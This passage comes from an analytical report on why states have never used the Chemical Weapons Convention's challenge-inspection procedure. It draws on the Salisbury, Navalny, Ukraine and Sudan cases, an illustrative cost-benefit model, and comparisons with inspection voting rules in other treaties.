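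Britain also invited the OPCW to make a technical assistance visit. Inspectors took samples from the victims' blood and from the city, and in April OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. The OPCW did not say who had made it, because Britain had asked only what it was. In July Dawn Sturgess died from the same kind of agent. Lillie's *Statement to the 109th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* marked the seventh anniversary of her death and again blamed Russia, which denies responsibility.

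Britain had reason to consider a challenge inspection in Russia because it had publicly accused Russia of making and storing small amounts of Novichok within the previous decade, as well as of one attack. But Russia could easily have moved a few grams out of a laboratory in the days between the request and the inspectors' entry. An inspection might have found documents or equipment, and it might just as well have found nothing and let Russia claim that the OPCW had cleared it.

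Russia called a special meeting of the Council on 4 April 2018 and proposed a joint investigation with Britain. Six members voted for the proposal, fifteen voted against and seventeen abstained. This vote is some of the best available evidence of how the Council behaves when one powerful member accuses another. Stopping a challenge inspection takes 31 votes. If 17 members had abstained on a proposal to stop one, at most 24 could have voted to stop it, and the inspection would have gone ahead. But the Council was voting on a different question, and governments might be less willing to abstain when doing so would send inspectors to a Russian laboratory.

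Two years later Germany used the same procedure. Alexei Navalny, Russia's leading opposition politician, fell ill on a flight over Siberia on 20 August 2020 and was soon moved to a Berlin hospital. A German military laboratory found a Novichok in his samples. At Germany's invitation, the OPCW took its own samples and confirmed the finding. Russia also asked the OPCW to send experts, but they never agreed on the terms.

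On 5 October 2021, 45 states parties put formal questions to Russia under Article IX about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny and Russia's investigation of it. Russia replied with questions of its own, and the 45 governments complained that it had not answered theirs. A state must reply to a clarification request of this kind, but the request gives other states no means of checking the reply. The 45 governments could then have requested a challenge inspection, but none of them did.

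Navalny died in a Russian prison colony in February 2024. On 14 February 2026 the governments of Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden informed Arias by letter that they had found epibatidine in samples from his body. This toxin occurs in a South American frog, and laboratories can also make it. Arias answered that the treaty covers such a poisoning whether the toxin comes from an animal or a laboratory, and that the states parties and the Council had to decide the next step. His account of the letter mentions no request for an inspection.

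### Ukraine's invited visits

Ukraine accuses Russia of using chemicals on the battlefield. By October 2025 Ukraine had reported more than 10,000 breaches since the 2022 invasion, according to Britain's envoy to the OPCW, Rampling, in *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Russia makes similar accusations against Ukraine.

The OPCW has made three technical assistance visits at Ukraine's request. The third concerned an incident on 28 February 2025 at a border guards' observation post near the village of Mariivka. Ukrainian investigators had collected two grenade shells, soil, plants and the remains of a drone. The inspectors did not gather these samples at the front, but they interviewed witnesses and checked the chain of custody (the record of who had handled each item). Two laboratories separately found the tear gas CS in the grenades and in the soil and plants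 around them. The two earlier visits had also confirmed CS.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. The reports are therefore good evidence that someone broke the treaty, but they do not establish who, because Ukraine had asked the inspectors only to identify the chemicals.

In July 2025 Ukraine asked Arias to take steps towards an independent body that could identify the perpetrators. Arias suggested that Ukraine take the idea to the other states parties. Britain thinks the Secretariat could do the work under existing mandates. The disagreement is about the Conference's decision of June 2018. One paragraph orders the Secretariat to identify attackers in Syria, and another is about the value of independent investigations everywhere. Arias read the second paragraph as a statement of principle and held that the Secretariat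 needs a new decision by the Council or the Conference for each new country. He accepted that the Secretariat could lend experts to an investigation run by Ukraine.

On 7 July 2025, Russia made its own request, asking the OPCW to receive samples that Russia said it had collected on Ukrainian territory. The Secretariat sent Russia questions on 21 July, and Russia replied on 17 September, only in Russian. The two sides were still discussing legal and technical problems in March 2026. One likely difficulty is that an invited visit requires the consent of the state whose territory is involved, and Russia was offering evidence from land that belongs to Ukraine.

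A challenge inspection would have been poorly suited to most of these incidents. Ukraine does not need one to bring inspectors to places it controls. It could request an inspection of a depot in Russia, but finding the tear gas CS there would prove little, since Russia may lawfully keep it for its police. The OPCW does not routinely inspect stocks of such gases. Ukraine's allies also accuse Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Grenades filled with chloropicrin would be much harder to explain, so inspecting a particular store of them would make more sense.

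### Sudan: the American accusation and the African questions

The dispute over Sudan is still open, and it fits the purpose of a challenge inspection better than any of the others. The Sudanese army has been fighting a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), since April 2023. The army's accusers claim that it dropped chlorine on RSF positions and, more recently, that it has a secret stockpile.

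Sudan faced a similar accusation in August 1998, when the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum with cruise missiles, claiming that it was involved in making a nerve agent. Many outside experts came to doubt the claim. Sudan did not become a party to the convention until 1999.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration imposed sanctions on the commander of Sudan's army, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan. *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the administration alleged, without publishing evidence, that the army had used chemical weapons. On 24 April the Trump administration formally determined that Sudan had used them in 2024. It announced this on 22 May, along with a finding that Sudan was violating the treaty, in a statement reproduced in Scoop's *Imposing Measures On Sudan For Its Use Of Chemical Weapons* (2025). New limits on American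 exports and government credit followed in June.

The United States made the determination under a 1991 American law, independently of the OPCW. Sudan (2025) denied the charge and complained to the UN that Washington had "completely avoided" raising the matter in The Hague. The complaint about procedure was fair, but Sudan could itself have invited the OPCW at any time. Instead, it set up a national committee on 29 May to investigate, while its foreign ministry said it did not believe the allegations.

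Benin, Chad and Mauritania then sent clarification requests to the Council in June 2025, and Guinea-Bissau supported them. Chad was not a neutral party, since neighbouring Sudan accuses it of helping to arm the RSF. Chad's *Request for Circulation of a Document at the 109th Session* (2025) had its diplomatic note issued as an official document, which let every member see the accusation in it.

Mauritania (2025) based its request on the American determination and on concerns that other members had raised. It asked whether anyone had used chemical weapons in the war, and whether Sudan possessed any or knew of any on its territory. It also asked when the committee appointed by Sudan's government would report, whether the committee had hired independent investigators, and how it could be impartial when that government had already rejected the allegations. These were sensible questions, and a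 government with almost no foreign intelligence service could easily ask them.

The chairman of the Council circulated Sudan's replies on 23 June. Under Article IX, a state that finds such a reply inadequate can ask again, and the Council can have the Director-General appoint a group of experts to examine the available information. If there is still no solution after 60 days, the state can request a special session of the Conference. For Mauritania, that period ended in early August 2025. There is no public record of an expert group or a special session on Sudan.

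The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) explains that the Secretariat cannot start an investigation itself. Arias told the Council in July 2025 that he had received no "sufficiently substantiated elements" about the allegations, and in March 2026 that nobody had sent a sufficiently substantiated request for further action. His statements imply that the United States had not given the Secretariat enough of the evidence behind the determination. Sudan Tribune reports that Sudan's delegation told the Council that an objective inquiry required access to the information behind the claims, and that Washington had agreed to supply some.

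Thin evidence would not, however, have allowed Arias to turn down a complete request for a challenge inspection.

### What journalists and former inspectors found in Sudan

The public evidence improved after the governments had taken their positions. In October 2025 the broadcaster France 24 reported that aircraft had dropped chlorine barrels on the Garri military base on 5 September 2024 and near the al-Jaili oil refinery, north of Khartoum, on 13 September. The RSF held the refinery at the time. Kimball points out that only the army had aircraft capable of such attacks. France 24 also traced the chlorine to an Indian exporter, which said the Sudanese buyer had promised to use it only for drinking water. That use is plausible because some 17 million people in Sudan lack safe water, so the presence of chlorine in the country is not evidence of a weapon.

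On 5 September 2026 the Washington Post published an investigation, summarised in allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026), that described documents and images pointing to 290 chemical munitions and two sites for making and testing them. Middle Eastern security officials had supplied the material, and they may have had a motive, since several governments in the region support one side or the other in the war. The newspaper consulted more than two dozen intelligence officials, inspectors and human rights experts, who found the material credible but said that nobody could confirm the programme without visiting the sites, talking to witnesses and examining the munitions.

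A few days later Euronews published a 32-page report by former OPCW officials, who had interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. Two of them, interviewed separately, described a military plane over the refinery, barrel-like objects and strange smells, after which about 20 workers had trouble breathing. The former officials considered the accounts credible and consistent, but they could not identify the substance or conclude that it was a weapon. They suggested looking for the refinery clinic's medical records and called on the OPCW and its members to investigate.

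Other specialists disagreed about what the evidence showed. Gareth Williams, a former senior OPCW official, told the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National that the pictures showed gas canisters adapted as munitions, and that making such munitions was itself a breach of the treaty. Lennie Phillips, a former OPCW investigator, also thought the material was consistent with a weapons programme but saw too little to judge whether anyone had used the weapons. Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, a former British army officer, thought the evidence clearly showed chlorine being turned into a weapon and that the army had most likely decided to use it.

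A challenge inspection is much better suited to investigating the stockpile than the attacks. Chlorine gas disperses quickly, and two years later inspectors at the refinery would depend mostly on witnesses and records. The government could not easily claim that bombs containing chlorine cylinders were for water treatment. Nearly 300 munitions are also harder to remove than a few grams of nerve agent, although the Washington Post's report on the stockpile has given the government plenty of warning. Inspectors would also need to be able to reach the sites safely.

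### Sudan, Washington and the offer of help

By the time this evidence appeared, the United States had started to call for inspectors. At the Council's July 2026 session, Sudan presented an interim report in which its national committee said it had found no evidence to support the allegations at the places it had examined. The American ambassador, Nicole Shampaine, replied that a national committee was no substitute for independent verification and called on Sudan to give the Secretariat "unhindered, transparent access". *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports the exchange and a second round of sanctions, which took effect on 20 July and included restrictions on Sudan's state-owned airlines.

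This was a call for Sudan to consent, even though the United States already had the right to request access that Sudan could not lawfully refuse. Earlier US statements had concentrated on sanctions. *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use (Sudan)*, which the United States presented to the Council in October 2025, described the sanctions as an initial step towards holding Sudan accountable. In November, the United States told the Conference that it remained worried about further use.

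Sudan answered that it had invited American experts to investigate on the ground and that the United States had ignored the offer. But in late June, according to Sudan Tribune, Sudan's ambassador to the UN, Al-Harith Idriss, had told the Security Council that an American team had already inspected four sites in Sudan and taken samples, and that nobody had then produced evidence against the army. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the invitations concerned a later visit. If the first visit took place, the United States obtained access through private talks and did not share the results, so the visit did not help the other states parties judge the accusation.

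Later in July the Sudanese foreign ministry softened its position. In allAfrica's *Sudan Rejects U.S. Remarks On Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026), it objects to the American criticism of the committee. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int’l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026), the government said that it was ready to cooperate and that the committee was never meant to replace the OPCW. Sudan Tribune reports that Idriss had also insisted that such claims belonged with the OPCW. By then both governments were saying that the OPCW should deal with the matter, but Sudan had not invited its inspectors and the United States had not requested a challenge inspection.

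The September reports added to the pressure. The OPCW told The National that the clarification process was continuing and that the Secretariat was ready to do more if formally asked. The newspaper's article named a challenge inspection as one way to begin an inquiry. It also cited unnamed sources who thought Washington might prefer to persuade Sudan to admit to a programme and destroy the weapons, which would give the White House a diplomatic success. In October a forum of African non-governmental organisations urged Sudan to open its sites (The National, *African NGO forum urges Sudan to open sites to chemical weapons inspectors*, 2026). At that month's Council session, Sudan's delegation repeated that it opposed any use of chemical weapons, according to Sputnik.

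On 23 November 2026 the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference that the OPCW had offered Sudan technical help to look into the reports of a stockpile. She also asked states with relevant information to share it with the Secretariat, according to Sputnik. Sudan would have to accept the offer before the OPCW could send anyone. *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026), the Sudanese state news agency's account of Sudan's speech to the same meeting, published by allAfrica, mentions the national committee's work but not the offer.

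The next day the Conference voted to give Sudan's and Rwanda's Council seats to Tanzania and Tunisia from May 2027. allAfrica presents this as a diplomatic setback for Sudan, but no reason is recorded in the vote or the published list, and Rwanda also lost its seat, though it faced no such accusation.

Sudan's seat on the Executive Council gives it only limited protection, because Sudan could not have voted on an inspection of its own territory. Once Sudan leaves the Council, another African state will be able to vote in its place, which will make an inspection of Sudan very slightly easier to stop. But Sudan will have less opportunity to influence the Council's other decisions about the case.

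### What states did instead

The table gives the status of each dispute at the end of November 2026. It includes Cuba's accusation for completeness, although the accusation fell under the Biological Weapons Convention.

| Dispute | Main accusation | What states used in place of a challenge inspection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, since 1997 | Undeclared weapons activities and research on drugs as weapons | Public accusations and American sanctions | Iran denies it; attacks hit one suspected site in 2025 |
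| Cuba and the United States, 1997 | Release of crop-eating insects from a plane | Consultative meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention | No firm conclusion |
| Syria, since 2013 | Hidden stockpile and repeated attacks | Special inspection powers, fact-finding missions, a team to identify attackers, sanctions and airstrikes | Findings against the Assad government; its successor is helping to find and destroy what remains |
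| Salisbury, 2018 | Russian nerve agent attack | Technical assistance visit and expulsion of diplomats | OPCW confirmed the agent; Russia denies responsibility |
| Navalny, 2020 | Poisoning with a nerve agent in Russia | Technical assistance visit to Germany and questions from 45 states | OPCW confirmed the agent; the 45 states rejected Russia's reply |
| Navalny, 2024 | Fatal poisoning with epibatidine in a Russian prison | National investigations and a joint letter to the Director-General in 2026 | Left to the states parties and the Council |
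| Ukraine, since 2022 | Chemicals used on the battlefield | Three technical assistance visits, training and sanctions | OPCW confirmed CS but did not identify the user |
| Sudan, since 2025 | Chlorine attacks and a secret stockpile | American sanctions, clarification requests, Sudan's own committee and an OPCW offer of help | Open; no known OPCW visit to the suspected sites |

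## Why the procedure has never been used: the explanations tested

Governments rarely say why they didn't request a challenge inspection, so most explanations come from outside experts. Asada, writing mainly about the United States and Iran, suggested four. A clean result might look like proof of Iran's innocence, Iran might demand an inspection in return, the request might expose American intelligence, and Washington might have had wider political reasons for not challenging Iran. These are reasonable guesses about one powerful government in the early 2000s, but they don't all fit the other governments that could have requested an inspection.

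### Fear of a request in return

At the treaty's first review conference in 2003, the United States accused Iran of holding blister, blood and choking agents. Iran's delegation denied it and in turn accused the United States of violating the treaty. Asada thinks a challenge inspection could produce the same exchange on a larger scale, especially if the inspectors found nothing and Iran felt entitled to revenge.

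A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, but the Chemical Weapons Convention contains no such right, so a refusal would break the treaty. In an April 2001 article, Tucker reported that India and Russia had started to copy American exemptions of this kind. He urged President George W. Bush to promise not to use the law, so that the United States could request an inspection without the other side claiming the same right to refuse.

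Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* offers two replies to the fear of retaliation. Several states could make the request together, so that no single state would be the obvious target. The Council would also probably stop a retaliatory request as frivolous or abusive. The first reply is sensible, but the second expects too much of the Council, because a vindictive state needs only about ten friendly members to abstain for its request to survive.

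Fear of retaliation explains American caution better than it explains other countries' caution. Britain had claimed since 1990 that it could open any of its sites to inspectors, so a retaliatory inspection should have worried it less. Ukraine was already under Russian attack, so a Russian request to inspect its sites would have been a fairly minor threat. The 45 governments that jointly sent Russia questions about Alexei Navalny could also have requested an inspection jointly and shared the risk of retaliation.

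Cuba never requested a challenge inspection of the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, although, according to Tucker, it accused the United States of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention there. Few accusers have had a suspect site on their own territory. According to Asada, a request would oblige the United States to admit the inspectors and Cuba, which keeps ultimate sovereignty over the land, to help them.

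### Exposing intelligence

A request must include the appropriate information behind the suspicion, and every government on the Council sees it. Asada points out that this could show the accused state, and any other violator, what the requesting state can detect. Leaving out the sensitive parts reduces this risk, but the requesting state must eventually name a site, and its choice also gives a clue to what it can detect.

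Greengarden argues that this was no obstacle in Syria, because victims and witnesses had posted thousands of videos of chemical attacks online. But a video of an attack seldom shows where the remaining weapons are, and a challenge inspection needs a location. Greengarden also cites American officials who believed that Syria had scattered its chemicals far beyond the three sites bombed in April 2018, some of them in schools and apartment buildings. Finding those places would have required the kind of intelligence that governments prefer to keep secret.

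Sudan allows a better test of the secrecy explanation. Until September 2026, secrecy could explain why the United States, which had published no evidence, did not request an inspection. That month the Washington Post published its report on the suspected stockpile, and any state party could have based a request on it. None is known to have done so in the next three months. Three months is a short time for a foreign ministry to act, but the report had largely removed the need to protect sources.

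### A clean result

Asada argues that the United States would find it harder to justify acting alone against a state it still suspected if the public took a clean inspection result as proof of innocence. He sees the same worry behind the objection the United States raised during the treaty negotiations to letting the Council rule on compliance.

The evidence from Syria is mixed. The United States, Britain and France bombed the Barzah research centre although inspectors had found nothing improper there, so a clean result evidently doesn't prevent a government from acting. But the result did give critics an argument, and Greengarden uses the inspectors' findings to question why the three governments chose Barzah as a target.

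### Time to tidy up

Experts disagree about how much a violator could clean up in the five days or so before inspectors enter an undeclared site. Asada quotes Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, who argued in 1992 that chemical weapons production is very hard to clean up and that modern equipment could find traces in a reaction vessel even after extensive cleaning. If so, inspectors could still find evidence after the delay, as long as they reach the vessel.

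The size of the programme also matters. The drafters designed the procedure to catch an arsenal, and according to Asada, the negotiators reportedly considered about one tonne of agent militarily significant. A plant that makes a tonne of nerve agent has reactors, storage tanks and contaminated waste for inspectors to find. But some of the best-documented violations since 2018 have been murders or attempted murders, and the amount of poison in the Salisbury and Navalny cases would have been small enough to fit in a pocket.

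The time limit is therefore a good explanation for why nobody challenged Russia over Novichok. It is a much weaker explanation for why nobody challenged Sudan over its suspected munitions. It is weaker still for Iran if that country held several thousand tonnes of chemical agent, as American officials told Congress in testimony that Tucker cites.

Governments may also doubt that a hostile host would keep to the timetable. Greengarden describes a delay before the OPCW's first inspection at Barzah, under the special rules for Syria. On 19 January 2017 the Secretariat notified Syria of an inspection planned for 29 January. Syria asked for a postponement on security grounds, and the team arrived on 25 February. The Council had required unfettered access, but Syria had more than five weeks to prepare and the team did not inspect every area.

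### What a request might be worth

An invented example shows how these worries combine. A government is 80% sure that another state has a hidden weapons plant. If the plant exists, inspectors have a 40% chance of finding proof. The overall chance of finding proof is therefore 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%, and the chance of a clean result is 68%.

Suppose that a finding is worth 10 to the requesting state, a clean result costs it 4, and making the request costs it 2 whatever happens. The fixed cost covers damaged relations, exposed intelligence and the risk of retaliation. The expected result is

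(0.32 × 10) − (0.68 × 4) − 2 = 3.2 − 2.72 − 2 = −1.52

The government should keep quiet, even though it is probably right about the plant. Only the assumptions change in the table.

| Change | Chance of a finding | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | −1.52 |
| The government is certain of the violation | 40% | −0.40 |
| Inspectors find proof 60% of the time | 48% | +0.72 |
| A finding is worth 15 | 32% | +0.08 |
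| A clean result costs 1 | 32% | +0.52 |
| The request has no fixed cost | 32% | +0.48 |
| A clean result costs 3 and the fixed cost is 1 | 32% | +0.16 |

Being certain of a violation isn't enough to make a request worthwhile, because the inspectors also have to find it. With the original gains and costs, the overall chance of finding a violation has to exceed 43%, so a government that is 80% sure one exists needs inspectors with at least a 54% chance of finding it if it does. Learning which building to search would help more than further proof that the programme exists.

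Two modest improvements can do as much as one large one. A joint request might reduce the harm each government faces whatever the inspectors find, by spreading the risk of retaliation. A government might also lose less when the inspectors find nothing if it presents its request as an attempt to clear up a doubt, as the experts at the 2002 Washington workshop advised.

Obstruction could also change the result. If half the guilty states that escape detection do so by blocking inspectors so openly that the requesting state gains 3 instead of losing 4, the expected result rises to +0.16. This assumes other governments treat obstruction as a sign of guilt, which is uncertain because an honest state may also block inspectors to protect military secrets.

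A clean result is easy to misread. With the same numbers, inspectors in 100 such cases would find 32 of the 80 real plants, miss the other 48, and find nothing in the 20 innocent states. So 48 of the 68 clean results, or 71%, would come from guilty states. A careful observer's suspicion should fall only from 80% to 71%, but newspapers might well report that the accused state had been fully cleared.

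Greengarden replies that the requesting state can ask again, since the treaty sets no limit on requests. That is correct, but the government would now be 71% sure. If nothing else had changed, the expected result of its second request would be −2.05. It would also be accusing a state that had just received a clean report.

Some of the benefit of a request goes to other countries. Suppose an inspection made violators elsewhere more cautious, and this was worth 5 to the other states parties combined. The world would gain a net 3.48, but the requesting state would still lose 1.52, so each government would have a reason to wait for another to make the request. These figures are invented, so they aren't evidence that real governments faced this choice, but the pattern would explain why so many governments praise the procedure and none uses it.

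### Cheaper tools

A request also has to be better than the alternatives. If asking formal questions were worth 1 to the government in the example, an inspection would be the better choice only if inspectors found proof more than 62.5% of the time.

Trapp explains that the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves states to weigh the political consequences of a formal procedure against those of a quieter approach. In its early years the OPCW usually treated missed obligations as implementation problems and offered help, to avoid the hostility that an accusation of non-compliance would cause. Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist, notes that several states settled their concerns through the convention's clarification procedure.

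Invited visits suit an accuser that controls the evidence. Britain and Germany had the victims, and Ukraine had the grenades, so all three could invite inspectors without Russia's permission. Russia has sought OPCW help with its own accusations against Ukraine, and in November 2026 the newspaper Izvestia reported that Moscow was counting on a visit by OPCW experts in 2027.

These tools explain why governments start with something milder than a challenge inspection, but not why they stop there when their concerns remain unresolved. The 45 states stopped there after Russia's replies about Navalny failed to satisfy them, and so has the United States, which has accused Iran for more than two decades without getting an answer it accepts.

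A government that merely wants to know what is in a building in another state can ask, but it also has no formal way to send inspectors there without appearing to accuse that state of cheating. In 1989 Britain proposed a middle option, an inspection that any state could request without alleging a violation. According to former negotiators whom Asada consulted, developing countries rejected it because it looked too much like a challenge inspection and would have brought more inspectors to their factories. South Africa raised a similar idea in 2000, and described a challenge inspection as telling another state, "I am pretty sure you are cheating".

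### John Bolton and the "last resort" view

On 24 January 2002 John Bolton, the American under secretary of state for arms control, defended challenge inspections before the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. He said some states parties had wrongly described them as "tantamount to an abuse of political power". He called the inspections a "flexible and indispensable tool" that could deter violators and establish facts. He also warned states violating the treaty not to be smug about their weapons programmes.

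Bolton did not name the states he was answering in the passage about the abuse of power. The most likely candidates are China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia, which were on a list that Tucker had published nine months earlier. They had argued that a state could request a challenge inspection only after exhausting every form of consultation.

India had compared an inspection to entering another person's house, which nobody should do casually or routinely. But Britain argued, in a paper Asada quotes, that challenge inspections would deter violators better if states used them reasonably often.

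The treaty's wording favours Bolton and the British, because Article IX's advice to consult first is "without prejudice" to the right to request an inspection. According to Greengarden, the European Union pointed out that an earlier draft said states "shall" make every effort to consult, and that the negotiators changed this to "should, whenever possible". Asada agrees with this reading, though he finds some merit in the developing countries' argument.

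A government might still respect the "last resort" view for political reasons. That could explain a delay, and in Sudan's case the clarification process was still open in late 2026. But respect for that view can't explain why the 45 states asked questions about Navalny and went no further.

The belief that a request is a hostile act probably has more influence than the legal argument. Jean Pascal Zanders, a chemical weapons specialist whom Greengarden interviewed, thought that states prefer not to "rock the boat". He expected Syria to return to compliance without any formal decision condemning it. Governments confronted Syria more openly than he predicted when the Conference suspended its voting rights in 2021, but they did so by a collective vote, which spares any single government from being the accuser.

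Bolton defended challenge inspections, but his own government was not ready to request one. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* quotes him as saying that it would be "risky to put a big burden on the OPCW" until it had solved its management problems. This may have been a sincere reason in 2002, when the organisation was short of money and heading into a leadership crisis. It can't explain why the procedure went unused over the following two decades, when the OPCW ran dangerous missions in Syria.

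### Does the Council's vote discourage requests?

The Council is unlikely to stop a serious request. Greengarden counted twelve Council members that had condemned Syria's chemical attacks and supported the 2018 airstrikes. If the United States, one of the twelve, had made the request, the other eleven could have protected it by abstaining, and ten abstentions would have been enough.

The requesting state also risks embarrassment. Suppose the United States requests an inspection in a state outside the Council, and 25 members vote to stop it, nine vote against stopping it and six abstain. The inspection goes ahead because the opponents are six votes short of a block. But 25 governments have publicly rebuked the United States, since a vote to stop an inspection is a vote that the request is improper. If the inspectors then find nothing, the Council needs 28 votes to make a formal finding of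 abuse, only three more than the opponents had.

The Council's power to stop an inspection could discourage a government that expected a hostile vote, but it is hard to find a dispute in which it did. Western governments had broad support against Syria, and Russia risked an embarrassing vote over Salisbury and lost heavily. Asada does not include the Council vote among his four reasons why the procedure has never been used. He says only, in a note, that the possibility of paying for an abusive request might influence governments in general.

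A rule that required the Council's approval would probably discourage requests more than the current rule does. The requesting state would face the same public criticism and a much greater chance of losing the vote.

### Too few suitable cases

A challenge inspection is useful only in fairly special circumstances. The accused state must belong to the treaty, the accuser must know where to look, and the evidence must be bulky enough to remain there for several days. The inspectors must be able to reach the site safely, and they must have no easier way to get access.

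Few of the disputes since 1997 meet these conditions. North Korea is not a party, Syria was already subject to stronger inspection powers, and the poisonings involved tiny quantities. Iran and Sudan come closest to meeting them. With so few good opportunities, the absence of requests is less surprising. If governments requested an inspection at one suitable opportunity in four, there would be a 56% chance that two opportunities would pass without a request.

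That calculation favors the procedure because it counts the long dispute with Iran as a single decision. The United States or any other state party could have requested an inspection in any year since 1997. The lack of suitable cases explains well why the procedure went unused in most disputes, but it does not explain Iran and Sudan, the cases that matter most for judging whether governments would ever use the procedure.

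### Has the threat worked without being carried out?

Supporters argue that the procedure can succeed without a single inspection. Asada describes deterrence as its central purpose, because a government that knows inspectors could arrive anywhere at short notice may decide not to build a secret plant.

The lack of requests for challenge inspections can't show whether the threat of inspection has deterred violations. States would have few reasons to request an inspection if the threat had prevented every violation, but there could also be no requests if nobody believed the threat and there were many violations.

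Even if the procedure deterred every violation, governments would still raise some false alarms, because they misread satellite images and believe unreliable informants. A working procedure should therefore lead to an occasional inspection of an innocent state. Governments have made serious accusations for almost thirty years without requesting a challenge inspection. This suggests that something other than compliance explains the absence of inspections, but it doesn't show that violators have realised this.

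Syria was not deterred. Hammoud (2026), in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, reports that the new authorities are working with inspectors to destroy weapons that the Assad government never declared. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014. But the Assad government was fighting for survival in a civil war, so its behaviour may be a poor guide to how governments with more to lose would act.

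Some evidence points the other way. Tucker noted in 2001 that India and South Korea had admitted to having chemical weapons stockpiles after years of denials. The treaty let any member demand an inspection anywhere, and the risk of exposure may have helped persuade them. They may equally have decided that the weapons were no longer worth keeping.

Better evidence would come from people who had to decide whether to cheat. Scientists from Syria's old programme are now talking to the OPCW and could explain whether their superiors worried about inspections, and whether that worry changed what they built or where they hid it. Papers from governments that abandoned a programme could show whether the threat of a challenge inspection influenced the decision. Files from the accusing governments would also help, especially if they record a private threat to request an inspection and what the suspected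 state did next. If a violator closed a laboratory after such a threat, that would be evidence of deterrence.

### Does a right disappear if nobody uses it?

Tucker warned in 2001 that the procedure would lose all credibility if the United States kept making accusations without requesting an inspection. The longer states waited, he argued, the more politically charged a request would become, and the more proof other governments would demand. He wanted the United States to request an inspection within a year, or help a close ally to do so. In 2021, the Arms Control Association was still urging states to set a precedent.

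In a book reviewed by NDU Press (2018), Busch and Pilat criticise the OPCW for not using challenge inspections against suspect states. The reviewer answers that such use may go beyond what the member states want. A more basic problem with the criticism is that only a state party can request a challenge inspection.

The legal right to request a challenge inspection doesn't expire. The treaty sets no deadline for using Article IX, and the votes needed to stop an inspection are the same as they were in 1997. OPCW (2022) records that the review conferences of 2003 and 2008 both told the Secretariat to stay ready for a challenge inspection, and the Secretariat still trains inspectors for one. Tucker feared in 2001 that states could lose the procedure if nobody used it in the near future, but it was still listed as an option for Sudan a quarter of a century later.

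Tucker's prediction about the burden of proof has held up better. The Director-General had already found the information on Sudan insufficiently substantiated, and a government considering the first request in the treaty's history would probably want unusually strong evidence. That makes a first request less likely each year, even if the right to make one is intact.

Using the procedure just to preserve it as an option also carries risks. Tucker acknowledged in 2002 that a badly executed first inspection could damage the treaty's credibility and its power to deter. The budget crisis that Deutsch reported adds to that risk.

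Asada proposes that a state first request an inspection in a friendly country to settle a technical question about compliance. He admits that this would be irregular, but thinks the treaty's wording is broad enough to allow it. A friendly inspection would give the Council its first real decision under the twelve-hour deadline and make later requests less shocking. But it would do little to deter a violator, who would know that the host had agreed to be challenged.

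## How similar voting and inspection rules have worked in other treaties and bodies

Trade law and the European Union have rules much like the red-light filter for challenge inspections, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. Governments have used some of these rules hundreds of times. Among other arms control agreements, one requires a vote to approve an inspection, and others have no vote at all. The comparisons are loose, since a tariff on shoes is much less sensitive than a search of a military laboratory, but most of these rules have been used in practice.

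### Two filters in the nuclear test ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (1996) was negotiated in the same Geneva forum as the Chemical Weapons Convention and followed it by four years. Any state party may request an on-site inspection if it suspects a nuclear explosion, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must vote for it within 96 hours. If they don't, preparations stop. Late in the negotiations, the United States and China settled on 30, a number between a simple majority (26) and two-thirds (34).

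If 25 members supported an inspection, five opposed it and 21 abstained, the request would fail because it needs 30 votes. If the treaty instead required three-quarters of all members to vote against an inspection to stop it, opponents would need 39 votes, and the inspection would go ahead.

The Council must approve an inspection before it starts, but the inspection can then continue for up to 60 days without another vote in favour. The inspectors send the Council a progress report within 25 days, and their work goes on unless 26 members vote within 72 hours to end it. If exactly 30 members approved the inspection and the other 21 all wanted to end it, those 21 would need to win over five of the original supporters. Drilling requires 26 votes in favour, as does extending the inspection beyond 60 days.

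The green-light filter is easier to defend here than it would be for chemical weapons, because the Council would know much more when it voted. A request must rest on technical information, such as readings from the treaty's worldwide monitoring stations, so an informer's story isn't enough. The accused state has 72 hours to explain itself, and the Council sees its answer before deciding. Waiting also does less harm, because radioactive gas from an underground explosion can take days or weeks to reach the surface, whereas a government could empty a small chemical laboratory overnight.

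Nobody has used either filter, because the treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and those still missing include the United States, China and Russia. North Korea, the only country to have tested nuclear weapons this century, has not signed it.

### The protocol that biological weapons negotiators never finished

From 1995, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to negotiate a protocol that would give the treaty inspectors. Their working draft contained two alternative voting rules in square brackets, which usually mark disagreement. One let an investigation go ahead unless three-quarters of an executive council voted to stop it, and the other required three-quarters to approve it. If eleven members of a 41-member council did not vote, neither side could reach three-quarters, so the investigation would go ahead under the first rule but not under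 the second.

On 30 March 2001 Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian ambassador who chaired the talks on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, presented a 210-page compromise text. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001) describes it as the focus of the next session. Under the compromise, investigations of a reported attack or suspicious outbreak would generally go ahead unless the planned organisation's executive council stopped them, while an investigation of a suspect laboratory or factory would need the council's approval.

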